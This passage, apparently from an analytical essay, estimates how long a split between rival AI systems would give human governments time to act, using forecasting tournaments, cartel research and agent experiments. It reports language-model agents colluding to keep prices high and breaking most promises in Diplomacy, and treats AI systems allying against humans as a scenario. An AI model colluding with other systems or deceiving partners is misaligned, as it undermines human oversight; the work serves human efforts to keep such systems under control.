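The best evidence for the defenders comes from four tournaments that the US government sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Forecasters estimated the chances of events such as a Russian missile test before a given date. The organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to up to an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning, which included comparison classes. In each tournament the trained forecasters were 6 to 12 percent more accurate than the others. All the questions were about the near future, and many had close precedents.

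There is much less evidence on forecasts of ten years or more. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* criticizes most arguments on the subject for relying on a few striking successes or failures. A proper experiment would take at least a decade to give a result.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few systematic attempts to score long-range political forecasts. It covers forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997, some reaching 25 years ahead. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25. Specialists averaged 0.034 on which countries would become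 declared nuclear powers, compared with 0.057 for others, but they had no advantage on changes to national borders (0.097 against 0.092).

Tetlock and colleagues chose variables that change slowly, with known rates of change between 5 and 25 percent over 25 years. They acknowledge that the samples were small and that the forecasters had little time to think. A split between AI systems might be over in days, and nobody knows how often such splits happen. So the study is encouraging about long-range forecasting in general, but it covers almost the opposite kind of question.

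A 2022 tournament came closer to the subject because it asked 169 specialists and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results that occurred, and specialists 24.6 percent. Individual forecasters did no better overall than a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events.

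Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with their views on long-run risks, so we can't use a good record to decide whose guess about AI rivalry to trust. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate did not materially change either group's views.

Tournament evidence therefore supports looking at past cases first, but it doesn't cover events without precedent. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) recommend Bayesian methods where no reference class exists. Forecasters estimate an outcome's probability from the evidence they have and revise it as more comes in. This makes a guess explicit and correctable, and the following calculation can do no more than that.

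### One estimate, with the corrections applied

All the inputs here are illustrative. Suppose the splits that people remember gave openings that lasted 8 years on average. Correcting for length bias halves this to 4 years, assuming, among other things, that the chance of closing is constant. Suppose also that the new rivals decide 1,000 times faster, and that this speeds up none, two-thirds or all of the process that keeps the opening open. The last step is to subtract the time humans need to notice and act, which is either two years or one month.

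| Share of the process that speeds up | Opening | Left after a two-year response | Left after a one-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 2 years | 3 years 11 months |
| Two-thirds | 16 months | None | 15 months |
| All | 35 hours | None | None |

The estimate depends most on what share of the process speeds up. Raising that share from none to all makes the estimated opening 1,000 times shorter, whereas omitting the correction for length bias only doubles the estimated length of each opening. As Amdahl's law implies, the exact size of the speed-up hardly matters as long as a third of the process stays slow.

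Response time matters next, partly because it determines how much of the process must stay at its old speed for humans to have usable time. If they need two years to respond, about half or more must stay at that speed, but if they need one month, 2 percent is enough.

Length bias can determine the result when the opening and the response are about equally long. Without the halving, the opening in the middle row lasts 32 months, so a two-year response leaves 8 months of it.

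The table also describes only an opening of average length, so even where it shows "none," some openings could outlast the response. If lengths follow an exponential distribution, as the halving assumes, and the same share of every opening speeds up, an opening outlasts a response of length r with probability exp(−r/m), where m is the average length of an opening. In the middle row, 22 percent of openings would outlast a two-year response. In the top row, where the table shows two years to spare, 39 percent would close too soon. But when everything speeds up, the chance that an opening outlasts even a one-month response is about one in a billion.

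### What carries over better than a duration

A third party can also learn things from old splits without having to convert years into hours. Cartels, groups of competing firms that agree to keep prices high, are a useful second source. Their members gain by cooperating at customers' expense, each could gain more by betraying the others, and an outside authority tries to divide them.

History can still help us estimate the order of events, because some steps have to come before others at any speed. Washington's approach to Beijing could work only once China had a reason to answer. Competition authorities offer leniency to firms that confess, but a firm that confesses while its cartel is still working gives up future profits from it. *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* (Harrington and Wei, 2017) points out that a firm no longer has these profits to lose once the cartel has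 collapsed, so it may be readier to report the cartel then. An AI system might likewise be willing to inform on its partner only after the partnership had failed. Where two steps don't depend on each other, though, their order can change, as it did with the exploitation and repair of software flaws.

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed many studies and found that cheating occasionally ended cartels, but new competitors and trouble renegotiating the deal did so more often. Economists had long assumed that cheating was the main threat. For AI rivals, this suggests watching for a powerful new system, or a change in circumstances that makes an old bargain unfair, at least as closely as for signs of betrayal. Some cartels also formed again after breaking up and lasted longer each time, which suggests that a pair of AI rivals that has fallen out and reconciled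 may be harder to divide again.

In some economic models from the same literature, a price war that looks like the end of a cartel is the punishment that keeps its members from cheating, and the cartel survives it. Humans who saw two AI systems attack each other could mistake a similar punishment for a split, approach one of them, and find that the two were still allied.

Outsiders can also cause splits. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) found that international cartels were significantly more likely to end after 1995, when authorities expanded enforcement.

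Researchers can test some of these causes directly on AI agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. Two agents with long time horizons kept prices 22 percent above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10 percent when one agent had a short time horizon and to 7 percent when one had less data about its competitor's prices. It was still 21 percent when one model was more than twice the size of the other. With three agents the markup was 36 percent, but with five it was only 3 percent. If this holds for more capable systems, a difference in strength alone won't divide them, but differences in time horizon or information might.

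Historical evidence about how long a third party takes to notice a split transfers fairly well to AI systems, because the third party is still a human government, even if AI helps it. US intelligence agencies took almost five years to recognise the Sino-Soviet split, if it began in 1956. Cartel authorities are not obviously quicker. Harrington and Wei estimate that a cartel has on average a 17 percent chance each year of collapsing, being discovered, or both. The chance of discovery alone is therefore at most 17 percent, even though these authorities have legal powers and staff dedicated to finding cartels.

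History can still help estimate the chance that an outsider gains nothing from a split between rivals. This chance is a proportion, so it needs no conversion into hours, though it can still change when the rivals get faster. In Crawford's eight cases, attempts to divide a coalition sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. A divider's own allies can be an obstacle because they may oppose concessions to an enemy, but The National Interest notes that attempts did not necessarily succeed even when the allies agreed. Splits that nobody noticed or tried to use also brought outsiders nothing, so the share of all splits that brought an outsider nothing must be higher than the share of these attempts that failed.

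### Comparing the reference classes

No class of past cases is at once similar to AI rivalry, large and easy to measure.

| Class | Similarity to a split between AI systems | Number of cases | How well durations can be measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits between states | A third party can take sides and much is at stake, but the rivals are slow and can't be copied | Few, and selected by fame | Badly, because start and end dates are disputed |
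| Cartels | Partners choose between cooperation and betrayal while an authority tries to divide them, but they are human firms under the law | Hundreds | Fairly well for the end, badly for the start |
| Price gaps in markets | Machines compete at full speed, but a gap has no intentions | Hundreds a day | To the millisecond |
| Experiments with AI agents | The participants are AI systems and can be copied and restored, but little is at stake | Over a thousand runs in one study | Exactly, but usually in rounds |

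Cartels probably deserve more attention than they get in arguments about AI. They last about five years on average, but Levenstein and Suslow found that many break up within a year and many others last five to ten years, with some surviving for decades. If alliances between AI systems also fell into a short-lived group and a long-lived group, a forecaster would learn more from what separates the groups than from the average.

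Research on cartels also gives a reason to doubt the halving in the estimate above. Economists disagreed about whether the cartels that authorities discover last longer or shorter than the rest. Harrington and Wei showed that if all cartels have the same yearly chances of collapse and discovery, the two averages are equal. With a collapse chance of λ and a discovery chance of ρ, both are

1/(λ + ρ − λρ).

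A cartel that would have lasted longer gives investigators more time to find it, but discovery also cuts it short, and the two effects cancel. When cartels differ from each other, the bias can run in either direction, though it was modest in the data Harrington and Wei used. For splits, the right correction depends on how they got onto the list. If people remember a split because an outsider exploited it and thereby ended it, the cartel result is the better guide and the 8-year figure may need little correction. If people remember it because they had many years in which to notice it, halving the figure is more reasonable.

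Experiments with AI agents are the kind of evidence that can improve fastest. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game of conquest in which four players have secret objectives and make private, non-binding deals. In 82 games, each with one person and three AI players, the person won 41.5 percent of the time. AI players drawn from a pool of six models won 22 percent from the same starting positions, while the best model did about as well as people. AI agents won less often when they could not negotiate (12.3 percent of games instead of 22.2) or were told to deal with only one opponent (16.7 percent).

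This is some evidence that freedom to change partners is valuable and that people can use it against AI players. But the game pauses during negotiations and gives people the same turns as the AI players, so it tests how well people bargain but not whether they can keep up with AI. The AI players also had no reason to treat the human as a common enemy.

Humans who needed something from one of two AI rivals might do better to ask it not to interfere than to ask for its help. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), language models played Diplomacy, a board game about alliances before the First World War, and broke 60 to 78 percent of their promises to support another player or join an attack. They kept promises of neutrality more often. Betrayal is a normal part of this game, so the rates probably don't carry over to other settings. The difference between the two kinds of promise may carry over,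 since staying neutral usually requires less of a player than helping.

### Data that would narrow the range

Historians could estimate how much of each past split depended on the speed of decisions. They would separate the time the rivals spent deliberating or exchanging messages from the time they spent waiting for armies, harvests, elections or a leader's death. For a third party that needs two years, even a rough estimate would help, because the result depends mainly on whether waiting took up more or less than half of the split. For a third party that needs a month, the threshold is 2 percent, and no archive is likely to be that precise.

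Experiments could also address this question. Two AI agents with conflicting goals would compete in real time for something slow to build or capture, while a human team watched and could make either agent an offer. Researchers could vary the agents' speed and the building time independently, and record how often the humans gained anything. Cahyono's method of saving and restoring agents would let researchers repeat each split with different offers.

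Such experiments need agents that reliably compete when left alone. Before settling on the task with the unsatisfiable rule, Cahyono tried two market games and abandoned both because fresh agents did not tend to compete. Without that baseline, nobody could tell collusion that persisted from ordinary behaviour.

The human response is the easiest input to measure, because testing it doesn't require powerful AI rivals. A government could give officials a mixture of real and false signs that two systems had fallen out, and time how long the officials take to reach a judgement, get approval and make an offer. Repeating the exercise with AI advisers would show how much the advisers reduce the delay and whether officials pick the right side more or less often.
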